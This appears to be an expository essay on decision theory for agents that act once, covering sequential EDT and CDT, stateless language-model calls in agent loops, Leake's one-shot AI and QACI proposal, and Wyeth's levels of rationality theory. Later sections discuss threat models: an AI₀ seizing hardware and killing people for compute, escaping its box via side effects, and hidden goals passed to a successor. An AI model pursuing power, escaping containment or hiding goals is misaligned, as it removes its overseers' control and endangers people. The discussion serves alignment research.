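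Memory also lets the agent use its first decision to gather information for the second. Suppose the ordering process places an order in each of two seasons, and both seasons will be of the same kind. Only the supplier of order B publishes sales figures that reveal which kind it is, and the shop's own accounts arrive too late to help. As before, the payoffs are 7 for order A, 5.2 for order B and 9.4 for a process that knows the season.

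If the process orders A twice, it expects 14. If it orders B first and reads the figures, it expects 5.2 + 9.4, or 14.6, so it should start with B, although A is better for any single season. If it loses its memory between the seasons, it can't use the figures, so starting with B is worth 5.2 + 7, or 12.2, and it should order A both times. Under a theory that covers one decision at a time, A would be the better first order in either case unless someone added the value of the information to the payoff of order B, and calculating that value requires looking ahead to the second order.

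### Predicting one's own later choices

Looking ahead requires the agent to forecast itself, since the worth of an action now depends on what it will do next. Everitt and colleagues extend evidential and causal decision theory (EDT and CDT) to agents that alternate between acting and observing up to a fixed last step *m*. After a history *h*, the value of an action *a<sub>t</sub>* is

$$V(h a_t)=\sum_{e_t}Q(e_t)\,\big[u(e_t)+V(h a_t e_t)\big]$$

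Here *e<sub>t</sub>* is the next percept, *u* is its payoff, and the last term is the value of carrying on with the agent's policy from there. The theories differ only in *Q*, the probability they assign to the next percept:

| Theory | Probability of the next percept |
|---|---|
| EDT, action version | $\mu(e_t\mid h,a_t)$ |
| EDT, policy version | $\mu(e_t\mid h,a_t,\pi_{t+1:m})$ |
| CDT | $\mu(e_t\mid h,\mathrm{do}(a_t))$ |

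The agent's model *μ* covers the world and the agent's own behaviour, and *π<sub>t+1:m</sub>* is its policy for all the remaining steps. The action version of EDT treats the next action as evidence, and the policy version adds the agent's later actions, including what it would do in situations that may never come up.

This distinction makes no difference for CDT. Everitt and colleagues prove that also intervening on later actions doesn't change the forecast of the next percept, because an intervention gives no evidence about anything before it. The two versions of EDT are equivalent at the last step, where no later actions remain, so they don't differ for an agent that makes only one decision.

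A longer toxoplasmosis problem distinguishes the two versions. As before, half the population has a parasite that lowers utility by 10, petting a kitten adds 1, and infected people pet kittens more often. This time the agent can first see a doctor, who removes the parasite for a fee of 4. If the agent doesn't go, it will certainly meet a kitten if it is healthy, but has only a 20% chance of meeting one if it is infected.

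Suppose 100 agents skip the doctor, and 50 of them are infected. Forty of the infected agents never see a kitten and fall ill. The other 10 and all 50 healthy agents meet one. Of these 60, 80% of the infected agents and 20% of the healthy ones pet the kitten, so 42 leave it alone, and 2 of those are infected.

Under the action version, skipping the doctor is no evidence about the parasite. The agent expects to fall ill without meeting a kitten 40% of the time, an outcome worth −10. The other 60% of the time, it expects to meet a kitten and leave it alone, with a 1 in 21 chance of being infected. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3. Seeing the doctor is worth −4, so the agent goes.

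Under the policy version, the agent considers how agents fare if they skip the doctor and would also leave a kitten alone. This excludes the 18 that pet the kitten. It also excludes half of the 40 that never meet one, because the formal model gives every agent a second action and makes both options equally likely when that action has no effect. That leaves 62 agents, 22 of them infected, so the policy is worth −220/62, or about −3.5. The agent stays at home because this is better than the −4 for seeing the doctor.

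Everitt and colleagues explain the result by saying that the agent takes its own restraint around kittens as good news about its health. The two definitions do differ, but this example is a fragile illustration of the difference because its numbers depend on the idle second action. If all 40 agents that meet no kitten stayed in the count, 42 of 82 would be infected, skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.1, and the policy version would send the agent to the doctor too.

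Under CDT the agent sees the doctor as well, since skipping the visit is worth −4.4 even if it pets any kitten it meets.

Two extensions of Newcomb's problem show what an agent may do once it can foresee its own choices. In the first, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. An agent that follows EDT can predict that it will take both boxes after looking, because its choice will no longer be evidence about the contents. Under the action version, looking is worth 501,000 and not looking is worth 990,000, so the agent turns down free information to control what it does later. Under the policy version, "look, then take one box" would also score 990,000, but the agent can't rely on itself to carry it out.

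In the second, before the prediction is made, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. An agent that follows CDT knows it would otherwise take both. It calculates that signing is worth $700,000 and refusing is worth $501,000, so it pays to constrain its later choice. An agent that follows EDT expects to take one box anyway, so it doesn't buy the contract.

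These agents still need to know that they will follow their plans. Everitt and colleagues give the agent a fixed lifetime and have it work out its choices backwards from the last step, so that it never plans something it would later reject. An agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead lacks this guarantee, because its horizon moves forward with each step. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that an environment that contains the agent may alter its algorithm, so that it might not act as planned.

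### A lasting agent as a chain of moments

*You Only Get One Shot* reverses the approach taken so far, which started with a simple agent and added a second decision as a complication. An embedded agent is part of the world its actions change, so each action also changes the agent, if only slightly. Whatever acts next is therefore not quite the same agent. On this view, acting once is the basic case, and we need to explain how a series of "actor-moments" comes to resemble one lasting agent.

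The post's answer uses three nested ideas. The broadest is successor engineering, in which an actor-moment shapes whatever acts later. Self-modification is the special case in which the successor is a changed version of the same system. Updating one's state is self-modification confined to one part of the algorithm, such as a memory. The driver's glove, the program that offers to erase itself, and a program that writes another program would then differ in how much they change and in how closely the later actor resembles the earlier one.

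The ordinary picture of a lasting agent works well for people and animals. The post suggests this is because evolution has favoured creatures that keep themselves and their goals intact, so they change little from one moment to the next. Artificial agents may not be bound by this, and could influence later actors in ways we wouldn't expect from the ordinary picture. The post offers the single-decision model as an aid to intuition and warns that it leaves out a good deal.

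One reader thought the post was really about short-sightedness. The reply suggested that a short-sighted actor-moment would at least have to be indifferent to whether similar actor-moments exist in the future. Most actor-moments would not be indifferent. An actor-moment that cares about next year will care who acts then, which gives it a reason to preserve its memory or goals even though it will never act again. Limiting the agent to one action therefore doesn't remove its interest in successors. The one-decision model must also assume that no later agent depends on what this one leaves behind.

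### Judging a decision that happens once

Even if a one-decision agent has no successor, it is unclear what would make its decision good, and researchers in agent foundations disagree about this. Some picture the universe as an enormous circuit and draw a box around one finite part of it. That part takes in information, calculates for a while, and produces a single output that serves some goal. A theory that requires agents to act repeatedly would not cover this part, although the part seems to be doing what agents do.

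The objection to this picture starts from the fact that a real agent doesn't know everything that follows from what it knows. Even if it has a sound view of the facts, it may not yet have learned how to respond to them. A well-designed agent may therefore get a calculation wrong at any given moment, so it is unclear what standard its single choice should meet. We can still ask that it improve over time, as long as it survives.

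For example, suppose a process has to bet on whether the trillionth digit of π is even, without time to compute it. Arithmetic fixes the answer, so the only consistent probabilities are 0 and 1, but a limited reasoner might sensibly say 0.5. That single answer is equally far from the truth whether the digit is even or odd. If the process answers 1,000 such questions and learns some patterns along the way, one can check whether the statements it called 70% likely were true about 70% of the time, and whether its later answers were better than its earlier ones.

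Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, takes this approach. Its probabilities may contradict one another at any particular time, but they become more coherent as it keeps running. Very little is guaranteed about its current forecast, even though there are strong guarantees about its long-run behaviour.

The objection also concerns where an agent comes from. A standard decision problem places an agent in a situation without specifying how it got there. But an agent that acts sensibly on its only turn is unlikely to have appeared by accident. A designer, a training process or evolution probably shaped it through many earlier attempts, and those attempts explain its good judgement. On this view, a theory of the single decision leaves out the process that made the agent competent.

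A cat is a good counterexample to the strongest form of this claim. People knew that cats pursue goals, roughly what those goals were, and roughly what a cat could learn, thousands of years before anyone understood evolution. A cat also has a short life and a small brain, so a theory of how agents behave in the limit of endless learning hardly applies to it. Long-run theories leave out the finite case, and in that respect the single decision may be the harder problem. But cats do learn, and they often get things wrong the first time.

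Bounded optimality partly answers the learning objection, since its standard applies even to a program that will run only once. But someone has to specify the situations the program might face and their probabilities. A designer who knew all those probabilities could use the standard to choose a program, but a limited reasoner halfway through its only decision couldn't use it to check whether it is reasoning well. The objection is therefore strong against any claim that the one-decision model explains rational thought, but weaker against using the model to identify the best output.

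### Stateless calls inside a loop

Many current AI systems combine a component that resembles a one-decision agent with software that makes it decide again. In a single call, a language model reads some text, produces some text and stops. If the provider keeps the model's weights fixed and discards the intermediate calculations, the model retains nothing from one call to the next.

The surrounding software lets a model that acts once and loses its state act again with a record of what happened. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes the usual loop. The software builds a prompt from the user's goal, the available tools and the results so far. The model outputs reasoning and an action, such as a web search. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until a stopping condition is met. The software holds the memory and controls when to retry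 and when to finish.

Each call may lose its state completely, but the record of what it did becomes input to the next call. The record then serves as the system's memory, and treating it as noise would leave out most of what makes the system an agent. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* reports that even apparently superficial changes to the prompt or to how the software records memories can change what the model does on the same task.

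The loop can recreate the absent-minded driver's problem if the record is incomplete. Suppose a model asks the software to order stock, the supplier's confirmation gets lost, and the software calls the model again with the original prompt. The second call has the same input as the first, with nothing to indicate whether an order has already been placed, so the model will probably give the same answer. A line in the record showing that an order went out at 9:01 would distinguish the second call from the first, serving the same purpose as the driver's glove.

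A written record also preserves only part of the model's earlier reasoning. Anything the model didn't write down is unavailable to the next call unless the model works it out again. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* cautions that even the reasons a model does state can be plausible stories made up after the fact, so a later call may rely on an explanation that had little to do with the earlier choice.

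The boundary between model and software is becoming less clear. Developers increasingly train models on the results of long sequences of tool use, which can teach a model to decide for itself when to stop, how to recover from errors and what to write down for later. The paper predicts that this will move more control into the model. Each call to such a model still ends after its output and may still keep no state, but training has rewarded the model for leaving notes that help later calls. Someone who examined one call on its own could describe it as a single decision, but would miss why the model wrote what it did.

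## Using the one decision to build a successor

A language model in a loop keeps acting because someone else wrote the software that calls it. A program that runs only once could write such software itself as its single output. Tamsin Leake, an AI alignment researcher, proposes building advanced AI as a "one-shot AI" that runs once, outputs one action and halts. Its operators then carry out the action. They could decide in advance to treat the output as a Linux command and run it.

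Leake expects the agent's single action to be building and launching another AI. She calls the first program AI₀ and its successor AI₁. AI₀ is close to a one-decision agent, since it acts once, halts and keeps no memory. AI₁ is an embedded agent that keeps acting, learns and may rewrite its own code. Actor-moments also shape whatever acts after them, but AI₀ acts solely to do so.

She argues that AI₀ is the right starting point because a program loses no abilities by stopping after one action, and because the task of such a program is easier to state than a continuing agent's.

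### One choice among 128

Leake calls one-shot AI "complete", meaning that it can produce the same behaviour as an AI that keeps acting, because its one action can be to output the code of such an AI.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of three steps and receives one of two observations after each of the first two. It has one decision point at the start, two possible ones after the first observation, and four after the second, for a total of seven. A deterministic policy picks one of two actions at each decision point, so there are 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 policies. An agent that stays switched on makes three choices in sequence, whereas a one-shot program chooses once among the 128 policies and prints its choice as seven bits for another machine to follow.

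Remembering its own actions gives the continuing agent no extra patterns of behaviour. Including those actions in the history gives 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 distinguishable histories, and 2<sup>21</sup>, or about two million, possible tables of instructions. But a deterministic policy already settles which actions the agent will have taken, so most entries in such a table are never used. The two million tables produce only 128 different patterns of behaviour, and the one-shot program can choose any of them.

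With *A* actions, *O* observations (at least two) and *n* steps, the number of decision points *D* and the number of policies *N* are

$$D=1+O+\cdots+O^{\,n-1}=\frac{O^{\,n}-1}{O-1},\qquad N=A^{D}$$

If there are two actions and two observations, the numbers grow as follows:

| Steps | Decision points | Deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 |
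| 5 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10<sup>307</sup> |

Each extra step squares the number of policies and then doubles it. The number also grows quickly with more actions and observations. With three of each, an agent that acts three times has 13 decision points and 1,594,323 policies.

No program could compare all 2<sup>1,023</sup> ten-step policies one by one, and even writing out a single policy as a table soon becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. A table for 30 steps takes about a billion bits, or 134 megabytes, and one for 50 steps takes about 141 terabytes. Code can be much shorter, and a policy like "repeat the last observation" takes one line for any number of steps. Most policies can't be written in so little code, because there are fewer than 2<sup>101</sup> programs of up to 100 bits, far fewer than the number of ten-step policies. This does little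 to weaken Leake's argument, because any continuing AI that people could build would itself run on code of a manageable length, and AI₀ only has to be able to print that code.

The output channel must be wide enough to specify the successor's policy. The ordering process isn't complete in this sense because it can print only A or B, and one bit can select only two of the 128 policies.

Suppose the shopkeeper gives the process a wider slip, with room for instructions covering two seasons. As before, both seasons are of the same kind, and only order B brings sales figures that reveal which kind. Without memory, the best plan was to order A twice, for an expected payoff of 14. Now the process can print "order B, read the figures, then place the order that suits the season", which has an expected payoff of 5.2 in the first season and 9.4 in the second, or 14.6 in total. The process still loses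 its memory but no longer needs it, because whoever follows the instructions will remember the figures.

This assumes that the shopkeeper follows the instructions. Let *r* be the probability that they carry them out to the end. Otherwise they order B, forget about the figures and order A next time, which is worth 12.2. The longer instructions are worth 12.2 + 2.4*r*, so they beat "order A twice" only if *r* is above 0.75. If *r* is 0.6, the process should print the slip that says "order A twice".

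A continuing agent's hardware may fail too, but the agent can notice partway through that something has gone wrong. AI₀ has to build that ability into AI₁ beforehand. AI₀ also can't wait for a situation to arise before thinking about it, the way a chess player waits to see the opponent's reply. It must either work out its responses in advance or write a successor that can work them out later.

Completeness concerns what AI₀ could output, so it doesn't guarantee that AI₀ would find the right program. Leake accepts that making an AI clever enough to think of designing another AI may be harder than making one that simply updates its beliefs as it goes. She suspects that suitable starting assumptions could point AI₀ towards designing a successor, and says she would be glad if this were the only problem left.

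### Handing embedded agency to the successor

Her argument from simplicity concerns what to ask AI₀ for. One could ask for the output that would make its later observations look like those of a good world. As Leake points out, the best answer would be to tamper with the observations. She wants instead to describe the world from the top down and ask which output would make the whole of it go best. Written as a formula, the task is roughly

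$$\arg\max_{a}\sum_{w}K(w)\,U\big(w(a)\big)$$

*a* is a string of bits that AI₀ might output. Each *w* is a possible world with a gap where the output goes, and *w*(*a*) is the complete history of that world once *a* fills the gap. *K* gives simpler worlds more weight, as AIXI's formula does, and *U* measures how good a history is. Unlike AIXI, AI₀ receives nothing back in Leake's version, so it has no reward signal to tamper with.

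AI₀ need not have any notion that it exists in a world. But if *a* is a program, the formula covers everything that happens to that program after launch, including damage to the computer it runs on. Suppose two candidates for AI₁ would run a business equally well, for a payoff of 100. The first doesn't recognise its own disk as part of the world, and has a 30% chance of erasing itself while clearing space, for a payoff of 0. The second protects its disk. An ordinary expected-utility calculation gives expected payoffs of 70 and 100, so AI₀ prefers the second. Leake expects AI₀ to recognise in the same way that AI₁ must keep its goals intact and pass them on reliably when it improves itself.

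This simplifies AI₀'s task. It compares programs from outside, as the designer in Orseau and Ring's framework does, and never has to reason about its own action as a fact about the world. But it still has to know a great deal about embedded agents to build a good one.

The sum over all possible worlds is also far beyond any computer, but Leake replies that AI₀ only has to guess well. Calculating exactly what a friend is thinking about would require simulating the universe from its beginning to the present. Yet people can tell that the friend is more likely to be thinking about his father than about the Pope's uncle, and an AI smarter than people should be able to guess at least as well. The example shows that an impossible calculation can have an easy approximate answer. It gives less support to the idea that AI₀ could forecast the effects of a new and very capable program, because people's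 guesses about their friends draw on years of experience with similar cases.

### The successor's decision theory

Leake is less sure that AI₀ would also give AI₁ the right decision theory. She worries that AI₁ might instead get a rule that AI₀ finds useful from its own position but that isn't the one people would want.

Suppose AI₀ follows causal decision theory (CDT) and knows that AI₁ will face Newcomb's problem. If the predictor examines AI₁'s code after the launch, the code affects the prediction, so AI₀ builds a one-boxer. If the predictor filled the opaque box before AI₀ produced its output, the code can't affect the contents, so AI₀ builds a two-boxer to gain an extra $1,000. A successor designed for both situations would take one box if the prediction came after its launch and two if it came before. If AI₀ followed evidential decision theory instead, it would build a one-boxer in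 both cases, as long as its output was evidence about the earlier prediction.

AI₀ can therefore pass its view of decision theory on to AI₁, so the choice of view is still necessary when AI₀ chooses a whole program instead of a single act. Leake thinks the result also depends on the question AI₀ receives, particularly the utility function in it. Her own way of defining the utility function would let people decide which decision theory the actions should follow.

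### A goal defined by hypothetical answers

*Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* divides the wider plan into defining a formal goal that leads to good worlds when an AI pursues it, and designing an AI that pursues it. Leake's candidate for the goal is QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval". QACI picks out a particular person mathematically and defines the goal by how that person would answer hypothetical questions, instead of writing human values down.

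The method has three steps:

1. Someone generates a very large random file on a computer, and the person reads it straight away.
2. If the file contained a question, the person would spend about a week on it and then save an answer with a recognisable signature. Since the real file is random, there is nothing to answer.
3. A mathematical definition locates the file within a model of the universe, replaces it with a question of the same length, follows the altered world forwards and extracts the answer.

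The file works as an address because several gigabytes of random bits are extremely unlikely to occur anywhere else by chance, so a description of a universe that contains them probably describes ours. In some ways QACI resembles the counterfactual oracle, which forecasts a world where nobody reads its answer. QACI also refers to a counterfactual world, in which somebody reads a question that was never asked in ours.

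The first question might be a request for a good way to score actions. A week is a short time to settle that, so Leake lets the person answer by asking for another week, with a message to the version of themselves who will receive it. By passing notes this way, they could in effect reflect for thousands of years. They could also arrange many such weeks in parallel, so that if a truck hit the person in one, those in the other weeks could notice the missing answer and carry on.

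In Leake and Persson's formal version of the scheme, AI₀ has a fixed body of observations and a single action to choose, whereas AI agents usually have a growing history of actions and observations. AI₀'s observations are two large files, one made before the random file and one made after it but before AI₀ starts. They might include an explanation of the plan, AI₀'s own code, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model. These help to identify the right world and the right moment within it.

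The possible actions form a finite set 𝒜 of bit strings. The person's final answer is a function that gives each of these strings a score, which can be taken to lie between 0 and 1. Leaving out how the scheme calculates the weights, AI₀'s task is to find

$$\arg\max_{a\in\mathcal A}\ \sum_{h}w_h\,s_h(a)$$

Each hypothesis *h* specifies a possible universe and where to find the files in it. Simpler hypotheses have larger weights *w<sub>h</sub>*, and *s<sub>h</sub>* is the scoring function that the person would return if *h* were true. AI₀ receives the whole mathematical expression. It can't evaluate the sum exactly, so it outputs its best guess at a high-scoring string, which the operators then execute.

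The hypothetical week comes before AI₀ starts, so AI₀ can't change the answer by manipulating the person, and it doesn't write the questions either. An AI that asked a living person what to do would have a reason to phrase the question to get the most convenient reply.

The expression scores actions, not worlds. Leake explains that AI₀ isn't told to care about the world around it, so she expects that, if it could, it would take over that world and kill everyone in it to get more computing power. It might also destroy itself along the way, because it doesn't understand that it is part of the world. Leake and Persson considered having the person return a utility function over worlds, but saw no advantage in requiring one.

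The top-down question requires AI₀ to compare whole worlds. QACI moves some of that work to the hypothetical person, who decides what makes an output good and may well choose to judge it by its effects on the world. AI₀ then has to guess both what the person would conclude and which program would satisfy them.

Leake and Persson consider an extension that would strain the one-decision model. AI₀ would see the internet as one enormous file that never changes, with ordinary software fetching each part when AI₀ looks at it. But each request would reach an outside server, so AI₀ could affect the world by choosing what to look up. Leake thinks the security risks probably rule this out.

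### Objections to the goal

The definition may find the wrong file or the wrong answer. Leake distinguishes accidental mistakes, which she hopes will average out, from deliberate ones. An alien civilisation or a later AI could fill its part of the universe with counterfeit files so that the definition selects its answers instead of the person's. To make this harder, the scheme favours answers that appear soon after the question and requires a signature on them. The signature has to be easy for people to produce but too hard for AI₀ to compute by any method, for instance because it needs a quantum computer and AI₀ runs on a conventional one.

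One reader worried that averaging the scoring functions would give hostile ones some influence over every choice, and suggested picking one hypothesis at random, according to its weight, and using only its scores. Suppose that hostile hypotheses hold 5% of the total weight. If AI₀ picks at random, there is a 5% chance that a hostile party determines the action completely, so the expected loss on the honest scale can be as high as 0.05. If AI₀ averages, a hostile party can promote an action over the honest favourite only if the action's average honest score is at most about 0.053 lower, because the gap *d* must satisfy 0.95*d* ≤ 0.05.

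The worst expected losses are nearly equal, but picking at random concentrates the loss in a small chance of disaster, while averaging spreads it over every case. Averaging looks better if disasters score far below good outcomes on the honest scoring functions. If the gap is small, a hostile party could exploit it. Leake and Persson suggest a bargaining rule instead of averaging, to make it harder for one scoring function to threaten another.

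Another objection concerns self-reference. The person's answer is a formula that may itself use the question-and-answer function. The person could answer "return 0 if this very call returns 1, and return 1 otherwise", which has no consistent value. Tarski's theorem on truth implies that a sufficiently rich formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. If this objection is right, the scheme must be defined in a stronger language than the one the person writes in, and the person couldn't refer to the entire scheme. Leake and Persson discard any answer that fails to evaluate properly, but they still need a definition of proper evaluation that covers such cases. Allowing only chains of questions that must end would probably avoid the contradiction, but it would give the person a weaker tool.

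Another criticism concerns whose answers to use. People have caused great disasters while believing that they were acting for the best, and it is hard to know whether they had bad values or made mistakes. A defender of QACI was only 60% confident that nearly everyone would reach similar values if they were rational enough. The critic replied that they wouldn't trust even their own extrapolated values, because a person who controls the universe may want different things than they would in an ordinary society. They would prefer to point the AI at a social process that most people had reason to trust. QACI could in principle lead to this, but only if the person whose answers it uses chose to give up control and recommend such a process.

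### When everything depends on what persists

With the ordering process, a theorist could often treat the record as noise, because the season depended on little more than the letter on the slip. AI₀'s output can't be treated that way, because it persists and goes on acting, and AI₀ achieves almost everything through it. Stray copies matter too, since a backup of AI₁'s code could affect the world as much as the launch did if another company found it, changed AI₁'s goal and ran it.

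AI₀ halts after its one decision, so it never has to trust its future self. But in choosing AI₁, it still faces the problem of robust delegation, which is how to create a successor that reliably pursues the original goal. AI₀ may be able to simulate AI₁ or prove things about its code, but it can't observe what AI₁ does after launch and then try a better design.

AI₀ also tends to overestimate the design it picks, because it picks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose the 128 policies in the three-step example are all equally good, and AI₀'s estimate of each one is off by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest estimate will be about 2.6 points too high on average. A continuing agent could abandon a disappointing policy after the first step. AI₀ could instruct AI₁ to reconsider its own design, but AI₀ would have to get that instruction right without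 testing it, too.

A critic of the plan argued that controlling an AI always requires a feedback loop that detects and corrects errors. The critic also expected an AI's hardware to come to favour whatever conditions it needs to keep existing, which might be deadly to humans. Leake answered that a one-shot AI has no such loop, because it never observes the results of its action. She thought AI₀ could give AI₁ error-correcting codes good enough to prevent corruption more or less for ever. She also argued that an aligned AI₁ that had become the dominant power would notice any drift towards killing people and prevent it, if necessary by shutting itself down.

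Her answer about feedback covers only AI₀. AI₁ acts, observes and acts again, so it has a feedback loop even if AI₀ didn't, and the critic's worry fully applies to it.

Leake and the critic have different errors in mind when they discuss error correction. Suppose AI₁ stores three copies of each bit and takes the majority value. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about three times in a million. More copies would reduce this further, so Leake's claim is reasonable for random damage. But if AI₀ misunderstood the goal, all three copies contain the same mistake, and the majority vote preserves it. The critic also argued that each higher level of a system brings new kinds of error that are harder to define, and that software can't track all the physical effects of the hardware it runs on. These are good reasons to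 doubt that error-correcting codes alone could keep AI₁ safe. But Leake's reply depends on a capable AI₁ noticing a large and growing danger to humans, and the critic's arguments don't show that it would fail to do so.

Her position also depends on people building an AI that is aligned enough to want to avoid such outcomes, and capable enough to do so, before it causes large-scale, irreversible damage. Leake states this as a belief and doesn't argue for it in the exchange.

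### The aim and the box

Leake acknowledges that AI₀ itself must actually pursue the question its designers wrote down and must affect the world only through its output.

A hidden goal in AI₀ would be more dangerous than the biased forecaster inside the ordering process, which could only make the process order the wrong stock. If AI₀ can output any program, a component with its own goal could use the single action to build a successor that shares that goal.

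Leake tries to make the first condition as narrow as possible. AI₀ should do its best to answer a mathematical problem, and nothing more. It doesn't have to understand human values beyond what the problem requires, or care about what happens outside the computer. She thinks this is difficult but much better defined than building a fully aligned agent from the start.

The narrow aim makes the second condition harder to meet. Only the output is scored, so AI₀ has no reason to avoid causing harm in other ways. More computing power would help it find a higher-scoring output, so an AI₀ that did exactly what its designers asked might break into other computers and take over as much hardware as it could. Leake proposes a strong box around everything except the output. The box would have to withstand software and hardware attacks from a program capable of designing a superintelligence, including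 attempts to escape through the physical side effects of its computation.

A reader of Leake's proposal objected that AI₀ would probably have to be strongly superintelligent to work at all. The reader preferred a system that becomes useful gradually, with its abilities increased only as far as the task requires. The reader thought an AI slightly beyond human ability could more easily reduce the danger directly, for example through biotechnology or computer security, than solve embedded agency and stable self-improvement and then build a successor. Another commenter pointed out that an AI able to guess correctly about simulated universes could presumably also guess correctly about dangerous technologies. People would then face the risks of a very capable AI before they benefited from AI₁.

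AI₀ could avoid some of the work by passing the question on instead of answering it. Leake suggests it might launch an AI₁ that gathers computing power to work out what the hypothetical person would say. The answer would be the same whichever program found it, since the mathematics determines it. AI₀ would still have to make sure that AI₁ did nothing irreversible while unsure of the answer. The critic who asked about people's values also raised this problem, and noted that Leake had identified it but hadn't offered a solution.

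### The state of the proposal

In *Orthogonal*, the 2023 founding statement of a non-profit for alignment research, Leake described QACI as the organisation's "foremost agenda for the moment" and expected significant progress within months to years. This was the initial plan and doesn't show where the programme stood in 2025 or 2026.

Leake and Persson believe that their formal version fills in most of the critical details, although they mark some definitions as tentative. They specify a goal but do not provide a working AI₀ to pursue it. One reader of *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* asked to see the approach applied to easier problems, which would be a sensible test of whether any program can make useful guesses about a goal of this kind. Leake also mentioned a possible simpler version that would identify the person as whoever was interacting with AI₀'s computer, and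 so would not need the random file.

Leake's open problems include building the box, or else giving AI₀ a goal that covers its side effects, and making the hypothetical weeks safe if someone launches a dangerous AI during one of them. Another is turning the scheme into a continuing AI, which would remove the restriction to one action. She warns that work on this could be dangerous and asks people not to publish it.

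## Whether the single decision is a separate problem

Someone could describe AI₀'s single output as an action, as a policy for AI₁ to follow, or as a new agent. Cole Wyeth, co-author of the work on joint AIXI, assigns these descriptions to separate theories. He thinks much of the dispute over decision theories comes from comparing answers to different questions. If he is right, a theorist can ask what makes a single action best without first explaining the rest of agency. Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, disagrees. He argues that even a one-choice problem is badly specified until someone explains how an agent could come to face it.

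### Action, policy and agent theory

Wyeth sets out his view in the essay that orders theories of rationality by how much they simplify, and in its sequel. He names each level after what it is meant to optimise. Action theory, the simplest, treats the agent as separate from the world. Policy theory lets the world respond to the agent's policy as well as its actions. Agent theory also treats the agent as a physical thing with limited computing power.

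The best choice for the shop differs at each level. If nobody is watching the process, the best action is to order A. If a supplier reads the program that eleven shops share, the best policy for the chain is to order B. If the order is due in four hours, the best program to install is the one that takes an hour. A theorist could accept all three without contradiction.

Wyeth places CDT in action theory and regards AIXI as arguably its general solution. He places functional decision theory (FDT), a logical decision theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, in policy theory. EDT belongs to both levels because its sequential version has an action form and a policy form. Wyeth thinks this makes the argument over whether CDT or EDT is better look silly. Only agent theory could settle which rule to build into a machine, and nobody has a general agent theory.

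He also doubts that policy theory is a natural place to stop, because it is odd for a world to respond to an agent's policy but not to the program behind it. If the world only runs simulations of the agent, he argues, CDT and EDT seem to become equivalent. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the predictor's simulation. If it is, taking one box causes the real box to contain $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking one box costs $1,000. Under CDT, the expected gain from taking one box instead of two is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, if the simulated agent cares about what the real one receives. Wyeth would take one box for this reason, but he would take both if he knew that he wasn't in a simulation.

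Agent theory can give strange answers. Wyeth remarks that if the world is about to flood, the best thing to build may be a boat. For a human, the best agent might require a rewired brain, and that answer is useless to someone who can't rewire their own.

### Three tests of a useful theory

In the sequel, Wyeth proposes three tests of whether a theory of intelligence is likely to be useful. One is whether its definitions are robust, meaning that arbitrary choices in the mathematics don't matter much. Turing machines pass easily, because adding symbols to the tape alphabet doesn't change what they can compute. A robust theory should also become only slightly less accurate when its assumptions are slightly wrong.

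Another test is whether an agent can learn whatever the theory leaves unspecified. Bayesian reasoners often start from different beliefs, but their forecasts tend to converge once they share enough evidence. Wyeth also wants a continuous version of the theory, which a computer can improve by many small adjustments, as in almost all modern machine learning. He expects this test to be the most controversial and considers it subordinate to the other two.

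His verdicts are roughly as follows:

| | Robust definitions | Learnable parameters | Continuous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action theory | Strong for prediction, weaker for AIXI | Strong for prediction; proved for AIXI only in restricted environments | Language-model training for prediction, partial for planning |
| Policy theory | Uncertain, since UDT alone has several versions that aren't equivalent | Doubtful for UDT | None known for FDT or UDT |
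| Agent theory | Poor, since the best agent depends on the kind of computer | Not expected | None that keeps its distinctive character |

Wyeth is fairly convinced that FDT is correct within its domain, but he thinks the domain is narrow. FDT does better than CDT mainly when agents are simple programs that can be copied exactly. He expects the logical connection between two large neural networks to weaken quickly when they differ slightly, and he sees no practical way to calculate it. On agent theory, he says that an agent living in Conway's Game of Life would probably look nothing like the best agent for our universe.

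He describes the sequel as an attempt to work through his own confusion, and says he is not an expert on current policy theories. He understands CDT and AIXI better than FDT, which may bias him in their favour. He also worries about motivated reasoning, because he fears that building safe AI may be impossible if action theory isn't enough. He accepts that anything people build will be an embedded agent. *We are confused about agency*, an essay in the same sequence, takes a similarly practical approach and recommends that researchers whose goal is AI safety concentrate on the confusions that seem relevant to it.

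The tests support action theory better than they support the one-decision model. Action theory includes agents such as AIXI that act many times, and the successes Wyeth cites in game playing, robotics and language model training come from systems that learned from long streams of data. A long history can outweigh a poor choice of starting weights, but an agent that decides once has only the evidence in its input. The distinction between actions and policies also doesn't distinguish agents that act once from agents that act many times.

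### Right acts and good policies

The philosopher William MacAskill drew a similar distinction several years earlier in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player does better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early than by thinking only about checkmate. MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be criteria for judging acts. The defenders of FDT mostly argue that agents who follow it end up with more utility, which is a claim about procedures, so on this reading the theories aren't rivals.

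MacAskill prefers to judge acts, characters and rules alike by their expected effects, a view he calls global CDT. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Global CDT can imply that defecting is the right act but that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, because other people can often tell what someone is like. He adds that the best procedure depends on the world. For example, if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, a parent should hope that their child followed another theory.

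*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* reports a related confusion. When people were asked how to evaluate a probability distribution over outcomes, they often replied with views on which distribution to use, or on how much an agent should know when it chooses a policy.

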